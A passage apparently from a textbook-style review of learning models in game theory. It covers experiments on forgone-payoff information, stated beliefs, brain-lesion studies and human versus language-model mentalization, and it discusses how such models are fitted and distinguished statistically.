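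The factors in front of the two expressions give the learning speeds. After many rounds, $Q$ is roughly $t$ times the player's average payoff, so belief learning is faster by a factor of about $\lambda$ times the average payoff, or slower if that product is below 1. With a precision $\lambda$ of 5, the factor is only about 1.7 for the 1/3 that Row earns in equilibrium, but about 40 for payoffs of around $8.

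An experimenter therefore can't tell whether people use forgone payoffs by looking at where play settles. A better test is to vary the information players get about forgone payoffs and their opponents' choices, because a belief learner needs it and a reinforcement learner would ignore it.

### Information in constant-sum games

Dilip Mookherjee and Barry Sopher ran a test of this kind in 1994, using matching pennies with fixed partners. Some players could see their opponents' payoffs and others could not. Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues report in *Supplementary information to the paper, "Knowing Me, Knowing You"* that choice frequencies tended towards the mixed equilibrium in both conditions. This is weak evidence for any theory of learning, because the equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies is to choose each side half the time, and players who learned nothing would also do about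 that. Equilibrium also requires choices to be independent from round to round, and these were not, so the players did respond to the past in some way.

Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) gave players full information and examined which parts they used. Eighty master's students at the Delhi School of Economics were split among four constant-sum games, with ten fixed pairs in each. Players had four or six actions, and the winner of a round received 5 or 10 rupees. Each player marked a choice on paper, and the experimenters collected the sheets, wrote in the opponent's choice and returned them. Players had three to five minutes between rounds and could see the whole history. They earned about 150 rupees on average, a quarter of a student's monthly room and board. If people ever form beliefs from an opponent's past choices, they should have done so under these conditions.

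Still, in all but one group, choices followed the average earnings from each action more closely than the expected payoffs implied by the opponent's past choices. The difference was sometimes small. For column players in the four-action game with low stakes, the earnings model gave the chosen action a typical probability of 34%, compared with 32% for the belief model and 25% for random guessing.

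Players' use of one inferior action in each game is more telling. This action was never better than a certain other action, and sometimes worse. A belief learner would choose it only by mistake, and higher stakes should make mistakes rarer. A reinforcement learner has to find out from experience how little it pays. In all four comparisons, players chose this action more often with high stakes (3% to 9.75% of the time) than with low stakes (0.75% to 6.75%). They chose it mostly in the first ten rounds, as one would expect if they were trying it out.

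There are reasons to be cautious about the main result. Average earnings differed more between actions than expected payoffs did, so the earnings model had more variation for predicting choices. When Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to these data, belief learning did better than reinforcement in some of the games. The treatments varied the number of actions and the stakes but not what players saw, so we don't know whether these players would have behaved differently with less information.

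### Entering a market

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, varied the information players received. In their game, six players decide at the same time whether to enter a market. Anyone who stays out earns $8. If $m$ players enter, each entrant earns $8 + 2(2.1 - m)$ dollars, which is $10.20 for a lone entrant, $8.20 for each of two and $6.20 for each of three. In the pure equilibria, two players always enter and four always stay out. In another equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22, and in many others some players randomise and the rest don't.

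Both reinforcement and belief learning predict that players will sort into permanent entrants and outsiders. If one player happens to enter slightly more often than the rest, the others earn less from entering and enter less often, which raises her payoff from entering. Duffy and Hopkins proved that reinforcement learners converge to a pure equilibrium with probability one, and that stochastic fictitious play converges to a point near one if the precision is high enough. Play may approach a mixed equilibrium for a while before it moves away, so sorting can take a long time.

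They recruited 54 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh and had nine groups of six play for 100 rounds. Players in the three limited-information groups saw only what they had just earned and didn't know they were playing a game with other people. Players in the three aggregate-information groups knew the payoff rule and saw how many players had entered in each round. Players in the three full-information groups also saw which players had entered.

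A reinforcement learner would behave the same in all three treatments. A belief learner would behave the same with aggregate and full information, because an entrant's payoff depends only on how many others enter, not on who they are. The table gives averages over the three groups in each treatment. The inequality index (a Gini coefficient) is 0 if all six players enter equally often and 0.667 if two players make all the entries.

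| Information | Entrants per round, last 50 rounds | Inequality of entry, last 50 rounds | Inequality of entry, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1.83 | 0.524 | 0.616 |
| Aggregate | 2.25 | 0.450 | 0.496 |
| Full | 2.09 | 0.584 | 0.650 |

With full information, one group reached a pure equilibrium in round 54 and another in round 85, and both stayed there until the end. The third group stayed at a pure equilibrium for only seven rounds. With limited information, the groups were close to sorting by the last ten rounds. This strongly supports reinforcement learning, since these players could learn only from their own earnings. The groups with aggregate information had sorted least.

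People evidently use forgone payoffs when they can work them out. Duffy and Hopkins related each decision to how much entering had added, on average, to a player's payoff in the rounds when she entered, and to how much it would have added, on average, in the rounds when she stayed out. With limited information, the first average had a strong effect (a logit coefficient of 0.74). When players could see the number of entrants, only the second average had a significant effect, with coefficients of 0.23 under aggregate information and 0.62 under full information.

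Such regressions need careful interpretation. When players had limited information, the second average had a significant negative effect, even though they couldn't have known it. Duffy and Hopkins explain that the two averages are arithmetically related, so one can pick up part of the other's effect.

Neither model accounts for the differences between treatments. With payoffs of about $8, belief learning should be many times faster than reinforcement at any plausible precision. Yet groups with aggregate information, who did respond to forgone payoffs, sorted no faster than groups who saw only their own earnings. Knowing who had entered did help, although neither kind of learner can use that information. It may be useful to a player who wants a reputation as a regular entrant. In one group with full information, three players competed for the two places, and their average payoff fell to $6.20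 in rounds 31 to 40, until one of them gave up. Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case, and with three groups per treatment, one stubborn player can have a large effect on the results.

The effect of information about forgone payoffs can also change over the course of a game. Alshaikhmubarak and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Huck and colleagues, in which people acted as competing firms for 600 rounds without knowing how payoffs depended on their choices. Some of them also saw what they could have earned against their partner's last action. These players cooperated more in the first 30 rounds but significantly less from about round 150 onwards. Belief learning would predict the later result, because players who see that they could have earned more by competing harder have a reason to do so.

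### Two roads and a traffic report

Noussair and Qiao (2026), in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, followed the effect of such information over time in many more groups. They had 48 groups of six people choose repeatedly between two routes. The cost of using route A equaled the number of people on it, and the cost of using route B was twice the number on it. The best split, four people on A and two on B, costs everyone 4 and is also an equilibrium. If everyone chose at random, the average cost would be 5.25.

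A player's payoff was a randomly drawn value minus her cost, so someone who saw only her payoff couldn't tell exactly how crowded the routes had been. Informed players saw the past congestion, so they knew what the other route would have paid. Each group played 40 rounds with nobody informed, 40 with half the players informed and 40 with everyone informed, in varying order.

Informing everyone made traffic less efficient at first and more efficient later. Noussair and Qiao's *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) reports the share of consecutive pairs of rounds in which both rounds had the best split. Among groups that began with everyone informed, this share rose from 6% in the first ten rounds to 38% in the last ten. It went from 17% to 16% with half the players informed, and from 10% to 11% with nobody informed. The early losses and late gains nearly cancelled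 out, so the average cost over all 40 rounds was between 4.55 and 4.59 in all three conditions.

Learning from forgone payoffs would explain the early losses. When route B was the better choice in the last round, every informed player on A has the same reason to switch, and if they all do, B becomes crowded. A few informed players can improve traffic, but six tend to overreact. This may also partly explain why aggregate information did so little to speed up sorting in the market entry game.

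Noussair and Qiao fitted self-tuning EWA and two "small sample" models to these data. In a small sample model, a player recalls a few past rounds at random and picks the route that did better in them. An informed player compares both routes in the same rounds, whereas an uninformed player compares rounds in which she took A with other rounds in which she took B. Each model's score measures how far it was from the average costs and route choices in each half of each condition. Missing every figure by one standard error would give a score of 1. For the first condition that each group played, self-tuning EWA scored 9.8, and the better small sample model, in which players recall only one or two rounds, scored 1.8.

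Most of self-tuning EWA's error came from predicting the average cost when nobody was informed. In Noussair and Qiao's version, uninformed players use their own payoff to infer all the levels of congestion that could have produced it, treat these as equally likely, and estimate what they would have received on the other route. Uninformed players in the small sample models don't do this. The result suggests that people learn from forgone payoffs they see but don't make elaborate inferences to reconstruct those they don't, although the models also differ in how much of the past they use.

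### Asking players what they expect

All the belief models so far estimate a player's beliefs from her opponent's past choices. Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter argue that this puts belief models at a disadvantage, because an experimenter can observe the realised payoffs that reinforcement models use but not the beliefs that belief models need. In *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets*, they therefore compared the models using beliefs that players had stated before each of 60 rounds.

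The game had the payoff table

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

and in equilibrium each player chooses Green 40% of the time. Before choosing, players wrote down how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each colour. They earned extra money for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule, which reduces the payment by the square of the error, so that a player who wants to earn as much as possible on average should report what she really thinks. There were 28 players with fixed opponents and 28 with opponents who changed at random. Another 26 played against fixed opponents without stating beliefs.

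The "stated-belief" model calculates the expected payoff of each colour from the player's statement and then applies the logit rule. The table shows how well each model predicted individual choices, measured by the MSD between the predicted probability of Red and the actual choice. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

| Model | Fixed opponents | Changing opponents | Fixed opponents, no beliefs stated |
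|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.121 | – |
| EWA | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.207 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.206 | 0.182 | 0.216 |
| Fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.222 |
| Reinforcement | 0.247 | 0.235 | 0.243 |

With fixed opponents, the stated-belief model scored as well as a model that gave the chosen colour a probability of about 65% in every round. The equivalent probability was about 56% for EWA and barely over 50% for reinforcement. Players switched colours often, and the stated-belief model's predictions changed with them, while the other models' predictions hardly changed from round to round. Among the 28 players with fixed opponents, the stated-belief model predicted both choices and changes in choice better than EWA for 22 and better than reinforcement for 20.

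Results for individual players varied widely around the averages. The stated-belief model predicted one player's choices almost perfectly, but for five of the 28 it scored above 0.22, little better than tossing a coin. These players either didn't act on their beliefs or didn't report them accurately.

Asking for beliefs may change how people play. Someone who has just written down that her opponent will probably choose Green is more likely to think about the best reply to Green. Nyarko and Schotter checked this by comparing how well the other four models fitted players who stated beliefs and players who did not. Only one of eight comparisons was significant, and only just (p = 0.049 for EWA). They also report that their earlier work found no change in behaviour when they stopped asking. These results are reassuring, but the four models fit so poorly in both groups that the comparison could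 easily miss a change in how closely people follow their beliefs.

A bigger limitation is that the stated-belief model uses a belief the player wrote down moments before she chose, an advantage no learning model can have because those models use only earlier rounds. A player might also decide on a colour first and then state a belief that justifies it. And the model doesn't explain where beliefs come from, so it can't predict play in a game unless somebody asks the players for their beliefs every round.

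Still, the comparison changes how we should read the earlier tests of reinforcement against belief learning. When fictitious play fits badly, people may still have beliefs but not form them by averaging their opponent's past choices. The stated beliefs changed far more from round to round than any such average would. A player who recalled only one or two past rounds, as in the small sample models, would have equally changeable expectations.

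### Reward errors and belief errors in the patent race

Brain studies can also show whether people learn about their opponents, without interrupting the game to ask. The two models predict different surprises after the same round of the patent race. A reinforcement learner is surprised only if her investment earned more or less than usual, while a belief learner may also be surprised by what her other investments would have earned.

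In 2012, Zhu, Mathewson and Hsu scanned people playing this game and looked for brain activity that tracked each of these prediction errors. According to *Patients with basal ganglia damage show preserved learning in an economic game* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), activity in the putamen, part of the striatum, tracked the errors of both models, while activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked only those of belief learning.

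Brain scans show which regions are active during learning, but not whether learning depends on them. The 2019 study therefore tested six people with damage to the basal ganglia (the group of deep structures that includes the putamen), six with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and 20 healthy people. They played 80 rounds of the patent race for imaginary money, against choices that other people had made in an earlier session. In another 80 rounds, they had to invest more than a "hurdle" set by a computer. The hurdles followed the same sequence of choices, but the experimenters didn't tell the players this.

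Zhu and colleagues estimated how the chance of repeating an investment depended on the payoff received and on "regret", the gap between that payoff and the best one available. A negative number for regret means people switched more often the larger the gain they had missed. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Group | Patent race: payoff | Patent race: regret | Hurdle task: payoff | Hurdle task: regret |
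|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.86* | −0.45* | 0.42* | 0.20 |
| Basal ganglia damage | 0.74* | −1.07* | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Orbitofrontal damage | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.75* | −0.26 |

Healthy people responded to missed gains in the patent race, where they faced human choices, but not in the hurdle task. Players with basal ganglia damage behaved much like healthy players in the patent race, but showed no reliable response to payoffs in the hurdle task. Players with orbitofrontal damage showed roughly the opposite pattern. In the patent race, EWA fitted healthy players and those with basal ganglia damage better than reinforcement alone did, but this was not the case in the hurdle task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people can still learn by anticipating an opponent after damage that impairs their learning by trial and error.

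The evidence for two separable kinds of learning is suggestive, but each patient group had only six people. The basal ganglia patients' response to payoffs in the hurdle task could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.29 and 0.82, which includes the healthy group's estimate of 0.42. The stronger evidence is that EWA described these patients' choices significantly worse than healthy people's in the hurdle task, but no worse in the patent race. All six had damage on only one side of the brain, so the intact side may have been enough for the patent race. The results for orbitofrontal damage depended on the version of EWA.

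### Opponents who reason back

Healthy players in that study learned differently when they thought they were facing people. Besides forgone payoffs, a player facing a human can consider that her opponent may be watching her too. Models that leave this out, such as fictitious play, are called first-order. In a second-order model, the player also accounts for how her own choices will change her opponent's.

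*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared these possibilities in two games. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The researchers told 67 people that they would play the employee against another person for 150 rounds, but the employer was an algorithm that took the employee's likely reactions into account. In the second game, 184 people played rock-paper-scissors against three algorithms for 40 rounds each. The simplest algorithm did not reason about the player, and the other two used first-order and second-order reasoning.

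Sohail and colleagues found that a second-order model called influence play fitted people's choices in the inspection game better than reinforcement learning, fictitious play or a fixed mixed strategy. People whose choices showed more second-order reasoning under the model also switched more often and earned more. Players simulated with the model chose to work 35% of the time and switched after 48% of rounds, close to the 34% and 46% observed in people.

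But the gain in predicting single choices was tiny. Influence play gave the action a person chose a typical probability of about 54%, less than half a percentage point more than the fixed mixed strategy did. Most of what these people did from one round to the next remains unexplained.

In rock-paper-scissors, the best model of human play was one in which players keep revising their belief about how deeply the opponent reasons. It beat a reward learner, fictitious play and both versions of EWA. According to this model, people adapted well to the simplest opposing algorithm, only partly to the first-order one and not at all to the second-order one, and their scores fell as their opponents became more sophisticated. GPT-5, one of several language models in the study, earned about as much as people in the inspection game and more than people in rock-paper-scissors.

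Higher-order reasoning was unusually likely to appear in these experiments because each algorithm followed a definite level of reasoning, and players could profit by working out that level. This also gave an advantage to models that represent such levels. Human opponents may change their approach mid-game or follow no consistent rule, as the players in Nyarko and Schotter's experiment seem to have done. Reasoning about a human opponent's thinking may therefore be much less rewarding, but Sohail and colleagues did not test people against each other.

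## How the models are fitted, and whether the fits can tell them apart

Many comparisons between learning models are nearly as close as the one between influence play and a fixed mixed strategy. Whether such small margins are evidence for one model over another depends on how researchers score the models and how often the best-scoring model matches the rule people used.

### Scoring four choices

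In maximum likelihood fitting, a researcher finds the probability of each of a player's choices under the model and multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole sequence. With hundreds of choices, this product becomes extremely small, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. In the small game, Row chose Up, Down, Up and Down. The table shows the probability of each of these choices under each model, with the same parameters as in the earlier examples.

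| Model | Up, round 1 | Down, round 2 | Up, round 3 | Down, round 4 | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross's rule | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.460 | −3.00 |
| Running total, ratio rule | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.571 | 0.429 | −3.20 |
| Payoff assessment | 0.500 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.525 | −2.79 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 0.777 | 0.076 | 0.777 | 0.378 | −4.06 |
| Coin toss | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −2.77 |

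A number closer to zero is better, so a coin toss scores better than all four models. Four choices are enough to show how the method works but far too few to draw any conclusions.

Fictitious play does worst because it gave Down a probability of only 7.6% in round 2. Row's prior counts helped it in round 1 by making Up the more likely choice. If it had started at 0.5 like the other models, its log likelihood would have been −4.50. The assumption about round 1 therefore changes its log likelihood by 0.44, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst of the three models that learn from realised payoffs.

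So far the parameters have come from the examples. To fit a model, the researcher looks for the parameter values that maximize the log likelihood. For Row's four choices, the best step size in Cross's rule is 0, the best starting strength for the running total is infinite, and the best precision for fictitious play is 0. With these values, all three models always give each action a probability of one half, because any learning makes them predict her choices worse. Payoff assessment does better with a step size of 1 and a precision of 1.39, which means that Row expects each action to give the same payoff as last time. Its log likelihood rises to −2.60.

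That improvement took two free parameters, and a model with more parameters can always fit at least as well as a special case of itself. The Akaike information criterion charges for them. With $k$ parameters and a log likelihood of $\ln L$, it is

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

which comes to 9.2 for payoff assessment and 5.5 for the coin toss. The coin toss therefore wins again. The penalty counts only the parameters that the researcher estimates, however, and not design choices such as the formulas inside self-tuning EWA.

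Researchers can also fit a model to part of the data and score it on the rest. If they hold out later rounds from the same players, a model can still do well by fitting each person's habits. Camerer, Ho and Chong held out whole players instead, and researchers can also hold out whole games.

The other common measure is the mean squared deviation. Let $D_i(t)$ be 1 if player $i$ chooses Up in round $t$ and 0 if she doesn't, and let $P_i(t)$ be the model's probability of Up. For $I$ players and $T$ rounds,

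$$\text{MSD} = \frac{1}{IT}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(D_i(t)-P_i(t)\big)^2.$$

The mean squared deviation (MSD) can rank models differently from the likelihood, because the logarithm penalizes a confident mistake much more heavily. Suppose that over ten choices one model gives the chosen action a probability of 0.9 nine times and 0.01 once, while another gives it 0.65 every time. The first model has the better MSD (0.107 against 0.123) but the worse log likelihood (−5.6 against −4.3).

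### One round ahead or the whole path

Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, distinguish two kinds of forecast that these measures can score. In a one-round-ahead forecast, the model predicts the next round from everything the real players did and earned up to that point. In a whole-path forecast, the researcher gives the model only its starting point, has simulated players play all the rounds against each other, and compares their average choices with those of the real players. Camerer and Ho fitted EWA in the first way, while Erev and Roth used the second for their twelve games.

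One-round-ahead forecasts can make a model look better than it is, because each forecast starts from the real history and the model's earlier mistakes don't build up. If people's choices come in long runs, a rule that they always repeat their last action will predict most choices correctly. But the rule can't predict how play will change, because a simulation based on it would repeat the first round's actions in every later round.

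But whole-path forecasts ignore the link between what happened to a particular player and what she did next, which is what a learning model is supposed to explain. They can also mislead when early luck matters. In the continental divide game, half the groups ended near 3 and half near 12, so the average final choice was in the middle, a number hardly anybody chose.

Researchers who simulate whole paths usually average the choices over blocks of rounds before computing the MSD. The models' ranking can then depend on the number of blocks, as Sarin and Vahid warned. Longer blocks can hide errors that change sign, but not constant errors. Suppose that real players choose Up half the time throughout 80 rounds. One model predicts 55% in every round, while another predicts 40% and 60% in alternate blocks of ten. With eight blocks of ten rounds, the first model fits better, with an MSD of 0.0025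 against 0.01. With four blocks of 20, the second model fits better, because its errors cancel out within each block and its MSD falls to zero.

Sarin and Vahid's round-by-round tests avoid the problem with blocks, but they need a lot of players. Erev and Roth's 500-round experiment had usable data from only nine pairs. With nine players in a role, the test rejects a forecast of 50% only if at least eight of them choose the same action. When Sarin and Vahid fitted payoff assessment to this experiment alone, the test rejected the model in 24 rounds for the row players and 23 for the column players. A correct model would fail about that often by chance at the 5% level, but a moderately wrong model could also pass such a weak test.

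### Starting scores and the zero of the payoff scale

A score model needs scores for round 1, before anyone has learned anything. A researcher can fix them by assumption, as Erev and Roth did for the twelve games, or estimate them along with the other parameters. But only the early rounds contain information about them. If 80% of a score carries over each round, only about 1% of the starting score is left after 20 rounds. Ichimura and Bracht show that a researcher could not recover the starting scores from one pair's play, even if the game never ended, but could do so with data from more and more pairs.

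Another assumption is about where zero lies on the payoff scale. This matters for EWA when players give forgone payoffs only partial weight, and *Empirical properties and identification of adaptive learning models in behavioral game theory* (Xie, 2021) shows that it can matter for a broad class of learning models, including payoff assessment. Adding 1 to every payoff in the small game would lower the log likelihood of Row's four choices under the running total from −3.20 to −3.64, even though the differences between her payoffs would stay the same. Setting one payoff to zero for convenience is harmless in a standard model, but here an economist who does so may be changing the theory she wants to test.

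Payoff assessment escapes this difficulty if the starting scores move along with the payoffs, as Sarin and Vahid's do.

### Recovering a known rule

When one model does best, a researcher can check how far to trust the result by applying the same procedure to artificial players whose learning rule she has programmed. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, did this for four econometric approaches meant to identify the rules people use in games. He simulated experiments and fitted the models to the simulated choices. All four approaches had difficulty identifying the rule that had generated the choices.

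A rough calculation shows why this is hard. Suppose the true model says that a player will choose Up with probability 0.60, and a rival says 0.55. Each choice then adds, on average,

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.55} + 0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.45} \approx 0.005$$

to the true model's lead in log likelihood. For the observed choices to be 20 times as likely under the true model as under the rival, the lead has to reach about 3, which takes almost 600 choices. If the rival said 0.40 instead of 0.55, 37 choices would be enough. Learning models that see the same history often make similar forecasts, particularly after a researcher has adjusted their parameters to fit the same data.

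When the forecasts are that close, the models' ranking can depend on the measure used. In *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games*, Feltovich (2000) ran an experiment with multistage games in which some players knew more than others. He compared a reinforcement model like Roth and Erev's with several versions of belief learning. Both kinds of model predict that play will circle the Nash equilibrium much more noticeably than it approaches it, and his players' behaviour was consistent with that.

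Reinforcement and belief learning also both did better than equilibrium on almost every measure Feltovich tried. Reinforcement did better than every version of belief learning on some measures, but worse than at least one version on others. The ranking also changed from one experiment to the next when he looked at other people's published experiments. His results are good evidence that people learn, but only very weak evidence about which of the two models describes how they do it.

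The game can also make the models impossible to tell apart. Ichimura and Bracht studied matching pennies, where equilibrium play looks exactly like EWA with a precision $\lambda$ of zero, whatever values the other parameters have. If people play close to equilibrium, the best-fitting precision is close to zero, and we can learn almost nothing from their choices about how much they forget or how much weight $\delta$ they give to forgone payoffs.

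The estimate of $\delta$, the weight that separates reinforcement from belief learning, is the least reliable. A realised payoff affects choices in proportion to $\lambda$ and a forgone payoff in proportion to $\lambda\delta$, so $\delta$ is the ratio of the second effect to the first. If both effects are estimated at 0.02, give or take 0.02, the ratio could be almost anything. Ichimura and Bracht found that estimating $\lambda\delta$ directly makes the maximum of the likelihood easier to find. But no change of formula can recover $\delta$ when $\lambda$ is near zero. Camerer and Ho had themselves concluded that data from matching pennies did not distinguish the two kinds of learning.

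### Recovering the parameters

Ichimura and Bracht also tested whether a researcher who fits the right model gets the right parameters, which is an easier question than Salmon's. Their artificial players learned by a running total with forgetting and chose by the logit rule. For each combination of experiment size and true parameter values, Ichimura and Bracht generated 100 data sets and tried to recover the starting preference, the share of a score that survives each round, and the precision of the logit rule.

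Maximum likelihood, applied to predictions one round ahead, gave good estimates as long as there were enough players. Minimizing the mean squared deviation (MSD) of those predictions was nearly as accurate. In 40-round experiments, the standard deviations of the MSD estimates were on average only 1% to 4% larger than those of the maximum likelihood estimates.

Whole-path fitting recovered the starting preference very accurately, but it recovered forgetting and precision much less accurately. In the 40-round experiments, its estimates of these two parameters varied 2.6 to 3 times as much as those from maximum likelihood and did not always become more accurate with more data. The version that averages choices over blocks, as Erev and Roth did, was unsatisfactory, with biases that sometimes grew with sample size.

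This test put whole-path fitting at an unusual disadvantage, however. For these comparisons, Ichimura and Bracht gave their artificial players no starting preference between the two sides of the coin. By symmetry, the average probability of each side stays at one half in every round, however fast the players learn or forget. The average path therefore contains no information about forgetting or precision, and no method that relies on it could recover them. The path would contain more information in a game where average play changes from round to round.

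Another reason to fit whole paths, unrelated to accuracy, is that maximum likelihood relies on every detail of the model for its precision. A researcher who trusts a model to predict the general course of play, but not each person's next move, may prefer to fit only the general course.

Ichimura and Bracht got more accurate estimates from five pairs of artificial players playing 40 rounds each than from one pair playing 200, although the total number of choices was the same. With five pairs, the standard deviation was smaller in 16 of 24 comparisons, and the starting preference was much easier to recover. They recommended shorter experiments with more players. But all their artificial players had the same parameters, so each extra player added information about the same learning rule.

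### When different people share one set of parameters

Much of the work that compares learning models begins by pooling players, estimating one set of parameters for everybody, although players may well differ. Wilcox (2006) showed in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* that if people have different parameters, pooling can severely bias the results towards reinforcement learning over belief learning. The bias can affect both the comparison of how well the two models fit and the weight each kind of learning receives in a combined model such as EWA.

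A player's past choices reflect her stable tendencies. Reinforcement scores depend on those choices, since only the action she chooses earns credit. A pooled reinforcement model can therefore capture each player's tendencies from her record, which then look like learning. A pooled belief model can't do this, because its scores depend only on what her opponent has done.

Suppose everyone is a belief learner and Up currently has an expected payoff 0.2 higher than Down's. Half the players have a precision of 2 and choose Up 60% of the time, and the other half have a precision of 15 and choose it 95% of the time. A player who has just chosen Up is more likely to have a precision of 15, so she has an 82% chance of choosing Up again, compared with 64% for a player who has just chosen Down. In the pooled data it therefore looks as if choosing Up had strengthened Up, even though nobody has learned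 anything from her own earnings.

In an extreme case, the two explanations are impossible to tell apart. Imagine people who never learn at all, each with her own fixed probability of choosing Up, and suppose that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among those who have chosen Up $k$ times in $n$ rounds, the share who choose it next is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

Roth and Erev's basic model predicts exactly this if both propensities start at 1 and every payoff is 1, so no amount of data on choices could distinguish these people from reinforcement learners.

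Payoffs usually vary, which helps tell a learner from a person with a fixed tendency, because only the learner reacts to them. But when most payoffs are positive, a running total of the payoffs from an option still partly reflects how often the person chose it. Yechiam and Busemeyer suspected this of their own total, in which older payoffs fade.

Wilcox's result casts doubt on pooled estimates of EWA in particular, since the bias would lower the estimated weight on forgone payoffs. It doesn't show that belief learning was the better model in any given experiment. Whole-path simulations avoid this mistake because they don't use the real players' earlier choices, which carry information about how the players differ.

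Pooling can also make the fitted precision parameter vary between games. Suppose half the players choose at random and half always choose the better of two actions. Then 75% of all choices go to the better action, whether it pays $1 more than the other or $10 more. A single logit precision would be 1.10 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. For this kind of reason, *Homogeneity Bias* warns against expecting a precision fitted to a mixed group in one game to hold in another.

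In *Learning and Equilibrium*, a review of learning theory, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) say little about the work that fits learning models to experiments. They give lack of space as the main reason, but also cite Salmon's evidence that experimental data can hardly distinguish between the models and Wilcox's evidence that treating all players as identical can largely determine the conclusions.

### Estimating differences between people

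The most direct remedy is to estimate the parameters separately for each player, as Cheung and Friedman did, but one person's choices contain little information. In Ichimura and Bracht's simulations of a single pair of players, 20% of a score carried over from each round to the next. Estimates of this share had a standard deviation of about 43 percentage points after 50 rounds and 12 after 500. When the true share was 80%, the standard deviation was about 8 points after 50 rounds. People who all learn in the same way could therefore look very different from one another in a short experiment.

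A compromise is to treat each player's parameters as random draws from a distribution and to estimate the distribution. If $c_i(t)$ is player $i$'s choice in round $t$, $\theta$ now stands for all her parameters, and $f$ is their distribution, the likelihood of her choices is

$$L_i = \int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} P\big(c_i(t)\mid\theta\big)\Big]\,f(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The formula computes the likelihood of a player's whole sequence for each possible set of parameters and then averages these likelihoods. A long run of Up from one person no longer counts as evidence of reinforcement if a very precise belief learner would have done the same. The researcher has to guess the shape of $f$, but Wilcox found that the estimates can be much less biased even when the guess is wrong.

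Bayesian methods suit this well because they estimate each player's parameters and how those parameters are distributed across players together, and pull extreme individual estimates towards the rest of the group. The economist James Bland works through such a model in *Application: Experience-Weighted Attraction*, using an experiment that Cason, Friedman and Hopkins published in 2010.

People may also differ in type rather than degree. Ho, Wang and Camerer (2008), in *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information*, fitted EWA to each player separately in games where players knew only which payoffs an unchosen action might have earned. They tried three assumptions about how a player estimates the missing payoff. She might use the last payoff she received from that action, average the possible ones, or guess correctly. Each assumption made the model's predictions more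 accurate. The players fell into two clusters, but neither matched traditional reinforcement or belief learning.

People may also switch between ways of learning. *Part-Time Bayesians* used statistical models that allow for this to study an experiment in which people updated their beliefs after wins and losses, without an opponent. Most participants relied partly on reinforcement and partly on Bayesian updating, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. If players in games do the same, even a separate estimate for each person will average over two rules.

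Recent methods infer the types of learner from the data. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025) fitted a mixture of learners to choices in a driving simulator and found three classes that differed markedly in how their preferences adapted. This was again an individual task. In a game, the same approach has to account for the dependence of each player's experience on her group.

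Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, clustered 2,938 people by their patterns of play across 50,390 decisions in public goods games. Two players may both contribute for a while and then stop, one in round 4 and the other in round 9 because her group kept contributing for longer. A round-by-round comparison would treat them as quite different, so the study stretched or compressed the time axis to line up sequences of similar shape before sorting the players into clusters. The sequences included the other group members' contributions as well as the player's own.

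The model fitted to each cluster inferred the rewards that players seemed to be pursuing from their choices, and allowed players to switch between a cooperative and a selfish intention. The results included the familiar free riders and steady cooperators, but also a group of "Switchers", 21.4% of the players, who often reversed course. Earlier classifications of play in these games had left between 18.5% and 32% of behaviour in categories such as "confused" or "other".

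The Switchers might have changing intentions, but a learner with low precision would also reverse often. The method sorts people first by what they did, and two people with the same learning rule can act very differently if one is luckier, so the types it finds do not necessarily correspond to different kinds of learner.

### Collecting data that separate the models

Researchers can collect more than choices when the choices alone don't contain enough information to tell the models apart, a problem that better statistics can't fix. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets*, for example, uses players' stated beliefs. *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon's follow-up to his simulations, describes an experiment that was also designed to gather other kinds of data. Its results supported the idea that people change their decision rule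 over time, whereas most of the models keep the rule fixed and change only its scores.

Another response is to find the game in which the models' predictions differ most before running the experiment. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, did this by computing a model's expected lead in log likelihood over its rivals if it were true. They applied the same calculation that gave 0.005 per choice for forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55 to every data set an experiment might produce.

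The game Balietti and colleagues used had two possible states, $a$ and $b$, and only player 1 knew the true one. She could choose Stop, which paid both players 1, or Go, in which case player 2 chose Left or Right and the payoffs depended on the state. When player 1 chose Go, player 2 could try to infer from that which state was more likely. The researchers considered 20 values each for the highest payoff and the probability of state $a$, which gave 400 designs. Even with five pairs of players and three rounds, there are about 35 trillion possible data sets, so they sampled likely ones instead of going through them all.

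Balietti and colleagues began with three models. In one, people play the equilibrium, apart from mistakes. In another, player 2 infers nothing from player 1's choice of Go. The third is fictitious play. They also asked experts to suggest experimental designs, which were more expensive and less informative than the computer's.

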